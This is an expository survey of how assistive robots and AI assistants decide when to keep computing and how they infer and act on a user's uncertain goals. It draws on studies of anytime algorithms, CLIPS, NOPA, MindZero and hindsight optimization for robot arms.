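Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the robot must first decide whether to do it, and before that whether that decision is worth making, and so on, it never makes the tea. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) study this problem for an agent that plans while it acts. They prove that finding the best balance of planning and acting takes at most polynomially longer than the planning itself, meaning that the extra time doesn't grow exponentially. But their construction may require running the planner to the end to find out when it should have stopped. Their practical method applies the one-step rule, assuming that each chance to think is the last, and repeats the calculation at every step. The repetition partly makes up for looking only one step ahead, because the agent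 can still decide to think later.

Another response is to give the decision about thinking a small, fixed budget. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the available time into three parts: solving the problem, planning how to solve it, and working out how to divide the time. They keep the last part short and constant by reducing it to a formula. In one example, the value of the answer after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt), so it rises quickly at first and then levels off. Such a curve is a performance profile, a description of how good an answer is expected to be after a given time. If delay costs c per second, the best time to stop is

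t = ln(k ÷ c) ÷ k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should stop after 9.16 seconds. Doubling c, the penalty per second of delay, cuts this to 2.23 seconds and lowers the net value from 0.23 to 0.02. If the penalty were 0.1 or more, the program should not think at all. The example allows 0.01 seconds for applying the formula.

A formula like this ends the regress only because someone has estimated k and c beforehand. If those estimates are wrong, the stopping time will be wrong too. A follow-up study, *Ideal Reformulation of Belief Networks* (2013; first presented in 1990), found that the benefit of spending time planning the solution depended heavily on how the value of an answer fell with delay.

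Rough limits can settle many decisions without a formula. The full value of another computation, before costs, lies between its one-step value and the value of certainty. At a belief of 0.6, the one-step value of a signal is 3, which exceeds its cost of 1, so the robot should continue. At 0.96, certainty would add only 0.8, so the robot should stop. At 0.857, the cost falls between the two limits, 0.29 and 2.86, and this is the only one of the three cases where the robot has to look further ahead.

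Callaway and colleagues use these limits in a learned rule that estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of its one-step value and the value of certainty, minus a weighted penalty for computing. The program finds good weights in advance by practising on many simulated decisions. A statistical fit to the exact values put all the weight on the one-step value when the penalty was high, and most of it on the value of certainty when the penalty was low, as one would expect if long sequences of computation are then worth planning for.

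In a task that involved choosing among two to five options with unknown chances of success, the learned rule scored 0.654 on average after subtracting a penalty for thinking. The best possible plan scored 0.660, the one-step rule scored 0.60, and always thinking for as long as possible scored 0.20. In a separate task that tested only when to stop thinking, the learned rule scored at most about 5% below the best possible plan and beat the one-step rule by 20% on average.

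These scores leave out the time the rule itself takes. The researchers counted it in a simulation of the tornado problem, where the official has 24 hours and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took about 1 to 3 milliseconds. Even if each choice took 3.6 seconds, the rule would use up the time of at most one simulation. Its choices led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations evenly among the cities. The scenario is hypothetical and favours careful selection because each simulation is slow. A kitchen robot whose computations take a few milliseconds would benefit less from careful selection. The rule also needs an accurate model of what each computation is likely to reveal.

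These methods make the regress manageable by not requiring a perfect decision at every level. A designer chooses in advance a rule that is quick to apply, and judges it by its results, including the time it takes. The rule may still work poorly when an assistant meets problems unlike the ones used to set it.

### Reserving slow reasoning for close decisions

PRISM, Fu and colleagues' assistant that speaks up only when the user is likely enough to accept help, uses one of the simplest rules for deciding when to think further. It first makes a quick estimate of whether the user needs help and would accept it. If the probability of acceptance is within 0.1 of the threshold for speaking up, the assistant makes one slower pass, which includes checking what would happen if it made the other choice. Otherwise it acts on the quick estimate. About 11% of cases went to the slower pass.

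The researchers compared this design with versions that always used one kind of pass. They used 233 recorded sequences of coding, writing and everyday activities, and a panel of three language models judged when help was wanted. All three versions caught every such moment:

| Version | Unwanted share of offers | F1 score | Tokens | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pass only | 28.9% | 83.1 | 510 | 176 ms |
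| Slow pass only | 24.8% | 86.8 | 693 | 312 ms |
| Slow pass near the threshold | 21.2% | 88.2 | 541 | 196 ms |

The F1 score combines the share of moments caught with the share of offers that were wanted. 95% of responses came within the time shown. Selective reasoning added 20 milliseconds to the fast version's time, while reasoning slowly in every case added 136 milliseconds.

The assistant saves time and tokens because it usually skips the slow pass. The gain in quality is less certain. If the slow pass were always at least as accurate as the fast one, using it selectively could not beat using it every time. Either slow reasoning made some easy decisions worse or the difference is partly chance, which is plausible with so few sequences. The large improvement also appeared only when the researchers weighted missed help twice as heavily as an unwanted offer. At the three other weightings,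 the selective slow pass changed the F1 score by 0 to 1.4 points. For what appears to be the same two-to-one setting, the score is 84.4 in another of the paper's tables, not 88.2.

Distance from the threshold is a reasonable guide to the value of thinking, but it can mislead. In the kitchen example, with the kettle free, a signal that is right 80% of the time is worth 3 points at a belief of 0.65, exactly on the threshold, before subtracting anything for the delay. It is worth 0.29 at 0.857 and nothing at 0.96, unless the robot plans to collect more signals. But a signal that is right only 55% of the time is worth just 0.46 even on the threshold, because it hardly changes the belief. The best width for the band therefore depends on how far a slow pass can shift the estimate, as well as on the stakes and how much the delay matters. PRISM uses the same width for every decision. Widening the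 band from 0.1 to 0.15 reduced its F1 score to 85.4 and increased its response time to 230 milliseconds.

PRISM also keeps the penalties for missed help and unwanted offers constant during a session. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that missed help does more harm near a deadline and that an unwanted offer matters less when the user is visibly stuck. Either change should lower the threshold as time passes, but the assistant usually can't tell how long the session will last.

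## How can an assistant have a usable guess whenever time runs out?

A stopping rule lets the robot decide when to stop computing, but often the user decides instead, by walking to the cupboard before the robot has finished. If the robot's program gives an answer only when it finishes, the robot then has nothing to act on. An anytime algorithm avoids this because the robot can stop it at any moment and get an answer, which tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. In the kitchen, such an algorithm could start with "heat water" and replace it whenever it finds a better action.

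*Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) credits anytime algorithms to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, and an essentially identical model, called flexible computation, to Horvitz. Dean and Boddy also introduced the term performance profile, which describes how the quality of an algorithm's answer changes with computation time. Most profiles rise quickly and then level off, as Shlomo Zilberstein described in a 1996 article on using these algorithms.

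### Programs that need to know their time in advance

An anytime algorithm is interruptible if the robot can stop it without warning. A contract algorithm needs a fixed running time before it starts. Given eight seconds, it might run a search so deep that it has no complete plan until the time is up.

A contract algorithm becomes interruptible if the robot runs it repeatedly, doubling the time for each run, and keeps the answer from the last run that finished. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds finish 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the start. If the user reaches the cupboard just before the 15-second mark, the robot has only the answer from the 4-second run. By then it has been running for almost 3.75 times as long as a single 4-second run would have taken. Just after the mark, the 8-second answer is ready and the factor drops to about 1.9. With more doublings, the worst-case factor approaches four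 but never exceeds it.

If each run is r times as long as the one before, the worst-case factor approaches r² ÷ (r − 1). This is 4 for r = 2 and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3, so doubling is the best fixed ratio. How much the extra time matters depends on the profile. With the profile 1 − e^(−0.1t), where t is in seconds, an answer is worth 0.98 after 40 seconds and 0.63 after 10, a quarter of the time. The difference is smaller for longer runs, since an answer is worth almost 1 after 80 seconds and 0.86 after 20.

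### Checking on a program that is still improving

When the robot does control the stopping time, it can fix the time in advance or check the program's progress as it runs. Suppose its current answer is worth 3 points. Each second of computing has an even chance of finding the best possible answer, worth 6, and each second of delay loses 1 point. The average answer is then worth 4.5 after one second and 5.25 after two, or 3.5 and 3.25 after subtracting the delay. If the robot has to fix the time in advance, it should run for one second. If it can check after every second and stop once it has the better answer, it needs two seconds on average and nets an average of 6 − 2 = 4.

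Hansen and Zilberstein's rule makes this choice at every check. Let U(q, t) be the value of acting at time t on an answer of quality q. The value of being in that position is then

V(q, t) = the larger of U(q, t) and the average of V(q′, t + 1)

where q′ is the quality after one more step. The average uses a profile that gives the probability of each q′ from the current q. A program works backwards from the last possible moment and stores the best choice for every quality and time in a table, so the assistant only has to look it up. The table allows for all later chances to stop, which the one-step rule ignores. However, Hansen and Zilberstein prove that the one-step rule does just as well if the expected gains never grow as the answer improves and each second of delay costs at least as much as the one before.

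Checking can take time too. If each check lowers the robot's score by 0.1 points, checking every second gives an average score of 3.8. If each check lowers it by 0.3, the average is 3.4, and the robot would do better to run the program for one second and act without checking. The full version of the rule therefore sets both how long to run the program next and whether to check at the end of that time.

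The table is only as good as the profile behind it. *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) points out that building a profile often means solving more than a thousand sample problems to completion, and that designers must repeat the work when they change the algorithm or the computer. A profile is also an average, so it may fit the problem at hand poorly.

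Their alternative, which needs no samples, records the quality of the answer about every tenth of a second, fits a curve that levels off, and projects it forward. The program continues as long as some point on the projected curve would be worth more than acting now, after subtracting a penalty for the extra time.

They tested it on finding short round trips through 50 to 90 cities, with 50 problems of each size. The new method, which uses a fitted curve, lost 1.1% to 1.6% of the achievable value on average, while Hansen and Zilberstein's table lost 1.8% to 3.7%. When both methods looked only one step ahead, the losses were 14% to 37% with the curve and 34% to 57% with the table. Looking further ahead mattered more than whether the predictions came from the curve or the table.

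The fitted curve beat the table by more when a simulated robot planned a path to avoid obstacles. It scored 88, 88 and 87 on three maps, while the table scored 79, 56 and 71. Svegliato and colleagues attribute this to large differences between starting positions, which an average profile can't capture. A real robot drove between boxes when the penalty for delay was high and went around them when it was low.

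In all these tests, the program could measure or estimate the quality of its answer as it ran. Hansen and Zilberstein warn that this is often impossible, because the distance from the best answer is unknown until the best answer is found. Goal inference has the same problem, since the obvious measure of quality is the probability the robot assigns to the user's true goal, and the robot doesn't know which goal that is.

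### Updating a set of weighted guesses

One way to keep a usable guess about the goal is to hold several hypotheses at once, each with a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2024 system, CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), updates them as follows:

1. List the possible goals, and give each one a plan and a starting weight. In the kitchen, tea and coffee start at 0.5 each.
2. When the user acts, improve each plan with a limited amount of search from the current situation.
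3. Multiply each weight by the probability of the user's action under that plan. After the step to the left, tea has 0.30 and coffee has 0.20.
4. Divide each weight by the total, which gives the same 0.6 and 0.4 as before.

The robot can act on its latest weights at any moment, but it shouldn't use a half-finished update. Suppose the user reaches the cupboard when the robot has updated the weight for tea but not for coffee. The weights are then 0.30 for tea and 0.50 for coffee, which would give tea a probability of 0.375 even though the step favoured tea. The robot should keep using the previous full set of weights until the new one is ready.

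CLIPS considers every goal on its list. When there are too many goals for that, a particle filter can work with a sample of them. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' 2020 method, each "particle" is one possible goal with one possible plan, and the sample from one moment guides the sampling at the next. Reweighting the particles can't help if the true goal is missing from the sample, so the program also needs a good source of new hypotheses. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) generates them from what the user has done so far. In its test, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell an unknown word. When "i" is on top of "n", the program proposes "pink" and then uses Bayes' rule to test the proposal against the person's moves.

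### Why the assistant's own moves are not evidence

CLIPS multiplies the weights by the probability of the user's moves but not the robot's, even though each plan covers both.

Suppose the tea is within the user's reach and the coffee is on a high shelf. A user who wants tea would expect the robot to stand still with probability 0.9. A user who wants coffee would expect the robot to fetch it, and would give standing still a probability of only 0.3. If the robot counts its own stillness as evidence of what the user wants, the odds of tea triple in each time slot it waits. After two slots, its belief in tea has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, although the user has done nothing. The robot first stood still only because it was unsure, but now it has a reason to keep standing still. A robot that fetched the coffee on a guess could become surer of coffee in the same way.

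An outside observer can use both sets of moves, if the robot really is following the joint plan. The robot itself is not, because it chooses its moves from its own uncertain belief. CLIPS therefore treats them as interventions, meaning changes that the robot made to the scene and that say nothing about why the user acts. It multiplies each weight by

P(user's action | current situation, joint plan)

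The current situation includes whatever the robot has changed, so the user's response to those changes is still evidence of what the user wants. If the robot brings coffee and the user pushes it aside, the user probably doesn't want coffee. The response can mislead, though. In the Lumière studies, participants tried out features that the experts had mistakenly suggested.

### Proposing goals and rejecting them

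*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) describes a helper for simulated homes in which a person sets the table, loads the dishwasher, stocks the fridge, prepares a meal or gets snacks. The helper has to find out which objects the person wants, how many, and where they should go. There are 661 possible goals.

A neural network compares the current scene with the starting scene and proposes 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicts the person's next 15 steps. If the person does something that isn't in the predicted plan, the helper discards that goal. When no goals are left, or when the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more. The remaining goals count equally, so if 12 of 20 include plates, the helper estimates a 0.6 probability that the person needs plates. This is stricter than weighting the goals by Bayes' rule, which would only lower a goal's probability after one unexpected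 action.

In one run, the person was setting the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the person walked towards the dishwasher, and the helper dropped goals that involved food stored elsewhere. At step 8 the person took a fork, and the helper went to get a plate, though it didn't yet know how many people would be eating or at which table.

In 100 test tasks set in two unfamiliar apartments, NOPA saved more time than a helper that followed the network's single most likely goal, and more than versions of NOPA that skipped the planning check or drew proposals at random. A helper that knew the true goal had a speedup of 1.29, meaning the person would have taken 2.29 times as long alone as with help. The methods ranked in the same order when ten volunteers took the person's place, though ten is too few to detect modest differences.

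Puig and colleagues trained the network on people working alone. Events happen in a different order when a helper joins in, so the network takes only the first and current scenes as input. But comparing two scenes doesn't show who moved what. If the helper fetched a plate by mistake, the network could attribute that to the person, and the planning check on the person's actions would then have to catch the error.

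### Combining actions with instructions

People often give instructions that make sense only in the context of what they are doing. In one of CLIPS's tests, a person puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

CLIPS assumes that an instruction summarises part of the joint plan. It lists short commands that would summarise each plan, and a language model estimates how likely a person is to phrase each command in the words the assistant heard. The resulting probability multiplies the weight, just as the probability of an action does. The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only one kind of evidence, on 30 puzzles about collecting keys to reach a gem and 25 household problems:

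| Evidence | Probability given to the true goal: puzzles | Household | Plan length relative to CLIPS: puzzles | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

Each puzzle had four possible gems, so guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, and inferring it from actions alone was barely better. The 100 people who judged the same puzzles gave the true goal 0.67 on average. Their ratings correlated with CLIPS's inferences at 0.93, which suggests they were uncertain in the same places as people's judgments.

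These results show how well CLIPS combines evidence, but they give little indication of how soon it could act. In the tests, it observed the person's moves, received the instructions, and then kept its belief fixed while it helped a simulated person. The lists also had at most 12 goals, and the researchers expect full enumeration to break down on much longer ones.

The planner inside CLIPS was an anytime algorithm. In the household problems, a large search budget delayed the inference unpredictably, while a small one made the cost estimates, and therefore the probabilities, unstable. The researchers replaced the planner with a formula that counts the remaining objects and movements. The formula was faster and steadier, but they had to derive it by hand for that setting.

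### Learning to do the inference

MindZero, Zhang and colleagues' system, does most of the expensive computing before the assistant meets the user. During training, a small language model watches part of a task and writes down several goals with probabilities q. A planner or a larger language model then estimates how well each goal explains the person's actions. The training reward is

sum of q × [log P(actions | goal) + log P(goal)] − sum of q × log q

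Training doesn't require labels for the true goals, because the reward depends only on the actions and on how plausible the goals are. In the kitchen, after the step to the left, the reward is highest, at −0.69, when the model assigns 0.6 to tea and 0.4 to coffee, which are the probabilities given by Bayes' rule. If the model puts everything on tea, the reward is −1.20. The last term rewards spreading the probabilities. Without it, certainty about tea would still score −1.20 but the correct belief would score −1.37, so training would make the model overconfident.

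The household tests support this. A model with four billion parameters sped the simulated person up by 2.3% before training and 19.1% afterwards. Training it without the spreading term gave a speedup of 5.2%, and training it to give only one goal gave 10.3%.

After training, the model needs only one pass to produce its guesses. On two-choice questions about a person's goal in the grid world, it was right 95% of the time and used 3.6 trillion operations. AutoToM, a method that reasons explicitly about goals and actions, was right 49% of the time with the same underlying model and used 344 trillion. AutoToM did no better than chance with so small a model, so this comparison doesn't show how well explicit reasoning performs when it works. On household questions, AutoToM with the much larger Gemini-3-Flash scored 80.2%, slightly above MindZero's best of 77.8%.

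In a trial with 12 students on four household tasks, MindZero sped people up by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model without MindZero's training. Gemini-3-Flash sped them up by 23.4%, but its lead over MindZero could easily be chance in so small a study.

Part of MindZero's lead in helping in the grid world may come from its instructions. Unlike the untrained models, it was told that the person always goes to the nearer block first and to list the blocks in that order. In the household tests, MindZero used NOPA's helping planner to choose its actions, but the study doesn't compare its guesses with those from NOPA's own inference. It is therefore unclear whether learned inference beats proposing and checking on the same tasks.

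MindZero's single pass works like a contract algorithm with a very short run time. It gives no guess until it finishes, and extra time doesn't improve the guess, so MindZero's belief about what the user wants improves only when the user does something new.

### Why a guess can get worse before it gets better

The stopping rules for anytime algorithms assume that answers tend to improve. A route planner can guarantee this by keeping its best route and discarding worse ones. Goal inference has no such guarantee. If the user wants coffee but steps left to get a mug, the robot's estimate of the probability that the user wants coffee falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

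More evidence still helps on average if the robot's model of the user is right. If the user can only step left or right, one who wants coffee steps left with probability 0.4, which lowers the robot's belief in coffee from 0.5 to 0.4, and right with probability 0.6, which raises it to 0.6. The average belief after the step is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, slightly higher than before.

The robot can't avoid those cases by keeping whichever belief was most confident, because it can't detect that the step was misleading, and the newer belief is based on more evidence. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for quality in a rule that monitors progress, since a drop in confidence may mean that the robot has just corrected a mistake.

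Even the average improvement may not level off as it does in Svegliato and colleagues' curves. In the cursor study, accuracy rose more in the second quarter of the path than in the third, which fits such a curve. In MindZero's grid world, the accuracy of the untrained models stayed very low for most of the task and rose only near the end. A one-step rule would have stopped early for lack of progress, and a curve fitted to the early results would have predicted little further improvement. MindZero's own accuracy rose throughout the task, so the shape depends on the inference method as well as on the user. To get a performance profile for goal inference, a designer has to measure it for the particular method and task and plot it against the user's progress, since more computing time alone adds no new evidence.

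## What can an assistant do while several goals are still possible?

Even with a good list of weighted guesses, an assistant may have to act while tea and coffee are both likely. Many assistants do nothing until they are confident enough of the most likely goal, and then help with that goal alone. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) calls this design predict-then-act. If the kitchen robot works this way and requires a confidence of 0.65, it stands still at a belief of 0.6 and earns nothing. A robot that evaluates each action for both drinks would heat water and earn 3 points.

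Heating water is a hedging action, meaning one that helps with several of the goals still possible. Puig and colleagues' household helper also hedged when it fetched a plate before it knew how many people would be eating.

### Blending the user's commands with the robot's

When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, predict-then-act usually takes the form of blending. The robot works out how it would move towards the most likely goal, and the arm carries out a weighted average of that movement and the user's:

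movement = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The robot's share of control, α, ranges from 0, where the user steers alone, to 1, where the robot takes over. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) proposed that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction of the user's goal. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) show that several older kinds of assistance fit the same scheme. For example, if a system takes over once its confidence passes a threshold, α jumps from 0 to 1. They conclude from a user study that the right share also depends on the situation and the user.

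Blending is simple and quick to compute, and it has worked well in many studies. Javdani and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The system averages the user's command with the robot's without checking the result. If the user is steering left around a vase and the robot's plan goes right, either path is safe, but the average may hit the vase. Blending also gives little help while the robot is unsure of the user's goal, and it can stay unsure for most of the task when the possible targets are close together.

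### Why the exact solution is impractical

Choosing the best action across all the goals can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. The robot can see the kitchen and everything the user does, so only the user's goal is hidden. In each slot the robot acts, the user acts, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal. A full solution gives the best action for every belief the robot could reach, taking into account what the user's later moves will reveal and how the robot will respond to them.

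*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) proves that finding the assistant's best actions while the user's goal is unknown is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists expect the time needed for such problems to grow exponentially with their size in the worst case.

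The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The user secretly picks one clause of a formula and wants it to be true. The user and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables, with the user choosing values at random. The assistant can be sure of succeeding only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the user does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is known to be PSPACE-complete.

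In this puzzle, the user's moves reveal nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues call such cases "pathological", since real users usually move towards what they want. They also study an easier setting, in which the user accepts any offer that helps and loses nothing by ignoring one that doesn't. Finding the best plan can still be PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule works well. The assistant rules out goals that are inconsistent with the user's actions, then makes the offer that would help with the remaining goals whose combined probability is highest. Each time the user turns down an offer, the assistant can rule out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With eight equally likely goals, it therefore makes at most three wrong offers. The guarantee doesn't cover the kitchen robot, because it loses 10 points when it fetches the wrong things.

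### Hindsight optimization

Javdani and colleagues replace the full problem with an approximation called hindsight optimization. It uses the cost-to-go of an action, which is the total cost of taking that action now and then doing whatever is best for a given goal. The robot calculates this for each goal, weights it by the goal's probability, and picks the action with the lowest sum:

expected cost of action = sum over goals of P(goal) × cost-to-go(action, goal)

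Each cost-to-go is an ordinary planning problem, because the calculation treats the goal as known.

Suppose the user will be in the kitchen for two more slots, and that heating water and fetching the right things each earn points only once. The best possible score is 13, from doing both in either order. If cost-to-go is the number of points by which the robot falls short of 13, the costs at a belief of 0.6 in tea are:

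| First action | Cost if tea | Cost if coffee | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the tea things | 0 | 13 | 5.2 |
| Fetch the coffee things | 13 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Heat water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A robot that first fetches the tea things for a coffee drinker loses 10 points. It then gains 10 by fetching the coffee things, but ends up 13 points short of the best plan. Heating water first loses no points, because it is part of the best plan for both drinks. With two slots left, no other first action is better, however sure the robot is about which drink the person wants. When the robot had only one slot, fetching the things for the likelier drink was better than heating water if the probability of that drink was above 0.65.

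Fern and colleagues tested versions of this rule in a computer game in which 12 graduate students crossed a grid to collect an object while an assistant opened doors for them. The assistant cut the number of actions they needed by 51% to 55%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In simulations, searching three steps ahead before applying the rule raised the saving from 54% to 62% but increased the computing time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In this game, at least, the assistant could provide most of the benefit without planning the whole sequence.

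### When no action helps with both goals

Suppose a cup and a block are both 40 cm ahead of a robot hand, with the cup 30 cm to the left and the block 30 cm to the right. Each is 50 cm from the hand. If the hand moves 10 cm forward, each is 42.4 cm away. The robot can therefore make progress without knowing which one the user wants.

If the hand is directly between the two objects, moving it 1 cm towards the cup also moves it 1 cm away from the block. When both goals are equally likely, these effects cancel out and the robot has no reason to move either way. If the probability of the cup is 0.6, moving 1 cm towards it reduces the expected distance to the user's goal by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 cm. In this position, the robot's assistance grows in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, so hindsight optimization behaves much like blending.

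The kitchen robot is in the same position when someone else is using the kettle, and the best possible score is then 10. With two slots left, fetching the tea things at a belief of 0.6 has a weighted loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Doing nothing has a loss of 0, because under the rule it is calculated as if the robot will fetch the right things in the second slot. Fern and colleagues note that doing nothing often comes out best under the rule when the goals are hard to tell apart.

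### Picking up objects with a robot arm

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) compared the method with blending in a study of 10 people with experience in robotics. Each person used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, and grasped each object once with each method. Both methods used the same program to predict the goal. For hindsight optimization, the researchers calculated each cost-to-go as if the user had let go of the joysticks and the robot would finish alone, which made the calculation fast enough to run 50 times a second.

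People grasped the objects faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less. The advantage was larger in trials that took longer with blending. But participants leaned towards blending when asked which method they preferred, averaging 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 meant no preference and 7 meant hindsight optimization. With so few people, that preference could be due to chance. The evidence that they felt more in control with blending was clearer. One participant was faster with hindsight optimization but said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

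The recorded movements suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the method let the robot control most of the movement and used the joysticks only to guide it to the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's movements, apparently because it was approaching the object in a way they would not have chosen. At least one of them still finished sooner with the robot's help.

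### Eating with a robot arm

The 2017 paper adds a harder task, in which people used a robot arm to spear one of three bites of food with a fork. Users of assistive arms rarely try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep pressing a button to switch between three modes.

Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the results of 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, blending, hindsight optimization, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite. The measurements cover only the time spent lining up the fork, because the robot always speared and served the bite automatically.

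Lining up the fork took 18.5 seconds on average with hindsight optimization. The blending system took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, and it helped only 31% of the time. With hindsight optimization, people speared the bite they wanted more often, finished faster and switched modes less than they did with blending or without help. Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes with it. Blending reduced joystick movement compared with no help, but made no clear difference to success, time or mode switches.

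The timing of the help probably mattered more than the amount. People first had to turn the fork to point downwards, which was the hardest part of the task and was the same for all three bites. Hindsight optimization helped with this from the start, while the blending system usually began to help only after the user had finished turning the fork. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me".

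Part of the delay came from how the blending system measured confidence. Following Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier experiments, it used

confidence = 1 − (distance to the nearest target ÷ D)

with a minimum of zero. Beyond the distance D, the confidence was zero however clearly the user's movements pointed to one bite. A blending system that used the goal probabilities might have started earlier. It would still have had little to go on while the user was turning the fork, because that movement doesn't show which bite the user wants.

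This time people both rated and ranked hindsight optimization above blending, even though it again left them feeling less in control. In the grasping task, the arm needed little turning, and blending helped with that when the hand was near the object. Javdani and colleagues suggest that people give up control more willingly when the robot takes over work they find tedious.

Full autonomy was the fastest method, but it ignored which bite the person wanted. On average, participants ranked it below steering without help, although that difference could be due to chance. With hindsight optimization, when the robot had slightly misjudged a bite's position, it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place as the user tried to correct it. The robot can be right about which bite the user wants in such a case, so weighing more goals doesn't help. The researchers suggest that the robot should detect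 this kind of struggle and help less.

### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

In the third task, the person and HERB, a two-armed robot, worked separately on the same four boxes. The person tied a ribbon around each box, and HERB stamped the top. They could not easily work on the same box at once, so HERB had to avoid the box the person was about to use. It could hedge by moving towards boxes that the person probably didn't want next.

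Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues (2016), in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, report a study of this kind with 28 people, and the 2017 paper gives a detailed analysis of what appears to be the same study. It compares hindsight optimization with two other methods. The predict-then-act robot waited until it was 50% confident of the person's next box, chose a different one, and finished stamping it without checking whether the person had changed course. The third robot stamped the boxes in a random order fixed in advance. After leaving out two people who did not follow the instructions, the results were:

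| Measure | Hindsight optimization | Predict-then-act | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the robot finished | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |
| Time until both finished | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |
| Trials with a collision | 0 of 26 | 8 of 26 | 12 of 26 |

A collision meant the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's. Hindsight optimization avoided collisions entirely because the robot kept updating its belief and changing its path, but it was the slowest method by more than five seconds overall.

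The comparison of times is somewhat unfair to hindsight optimization. The other two robots used a separate motion planner that produced more efficient movements, so the delay came partly from the software that moved the arm. The experiment can't show how long each method would take with equally good movements. But a robot that keeps adjusting to the person may always lose some speed, and in this experiment the person usually finished first, so the robot determined the total time.

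People spent 0.46 seconds idle on average with hindsight optimization and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order. Pellegrinelli and colleagues say hindsight optimization also reduced idle time compared with predict-then-act, but in the 2017 analysis only the difference from the fixed order was statistically significant. Participants' ratings depended on whether a collision had occurred, and once the analysis took collisions into account, the method made no clear difference to the ratings.

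### Acting as if the answer is about to arrive

Hindsight optimization assumes the user's goal will become known immediately after the next action. Its cost estimate is therefore never higher than the true cost of the best plan, and can be much lower. The method also assigns no value to actions that only provide information.

In the two-slot kitchen example, suppose the robot can use the first slot to move to where it can see which tin the user is reaching for. It earns nothing in that slot, but then fetches the right things and earns 10 points in the second. Hindsight optimization rates this move 3 points worse than heating water, the same as doing nothing, so it chooses to heat water. That is the right choice if the user's drink becomes clear by the second slot, because the robot then earns 13 points in total. But if the user stands still, the robot still gives tea a probability of only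 0.6, and fetching the tea things is worth 2 points on average. Heating water first then earns an average of 5 points in total, compared with 10 for moving to look.

The method can also make the robot wait indefinitely. Suppose someone is using the kettle, there is no deadline, and the robot loses 1 point for each slot of delay. At a belief of 0.6, the robot estimates that it will lose only 1 point by waiting, because it expects to know the drink in the next slot. If the user stands still, the robot repeats this estimate in every slot and keeps waiting. Fetching the tea things immediately would have been worth 2 points.

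Javdani and colleagues argue that these problems seldom matter when a person is steering a robot arm, because the person's commands keep supplying evidence. To gather information deliberately, the robot would have to move the arm to where the user's next command would differ most between goals, which they expect people to find frustrating. In the gift-wrapping task, the robot could not gather evidence by its own movements. The assumption is much riskier for an assistant that sees little of what the user does. The obvious remedy is an action that gathers information, such as asking the user a question. Fern and colleagues expect that searching a few steps ahead would be enough to show the benefit of asking.

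Hindsight optimization also averages only over the goals on its list. If the user wants something else, the robot may move confidently towards a compromise between several wrong targets. Zurek and colleagues' method addresses this problem by returning control to the user when no known goal explains their movements.

### Users who adapt to the help

Javdani and colleagues' model also assumes that people steer as if the robot were not helping, but their own participants did not. One person in the grasping study never steered along one of the three directions of movement, because the robot always moved along it towards all the objects. This did no harm, since the robot leaves its belief unchanged when the user gives no command. People who pushed against the robot may have caused more trouble, because the robot interpreted their responses to its movement as evidence about which object they wanted.

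In work that Javdani and colleagues describe, Stefanos Nikolaidis and others modelled each user as having an "adaptability", the probability that the user will change goals in response to the robot's actions. The robot estimates it during the task, and in some versions steers adaptable users towards a better goal. The calculations become impractical when the arm can move continuously in any direction. Steering is also appropriate only if users don't much mind which goal they reach. A participant in the feeding study did mind, and complained that full autonomy "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

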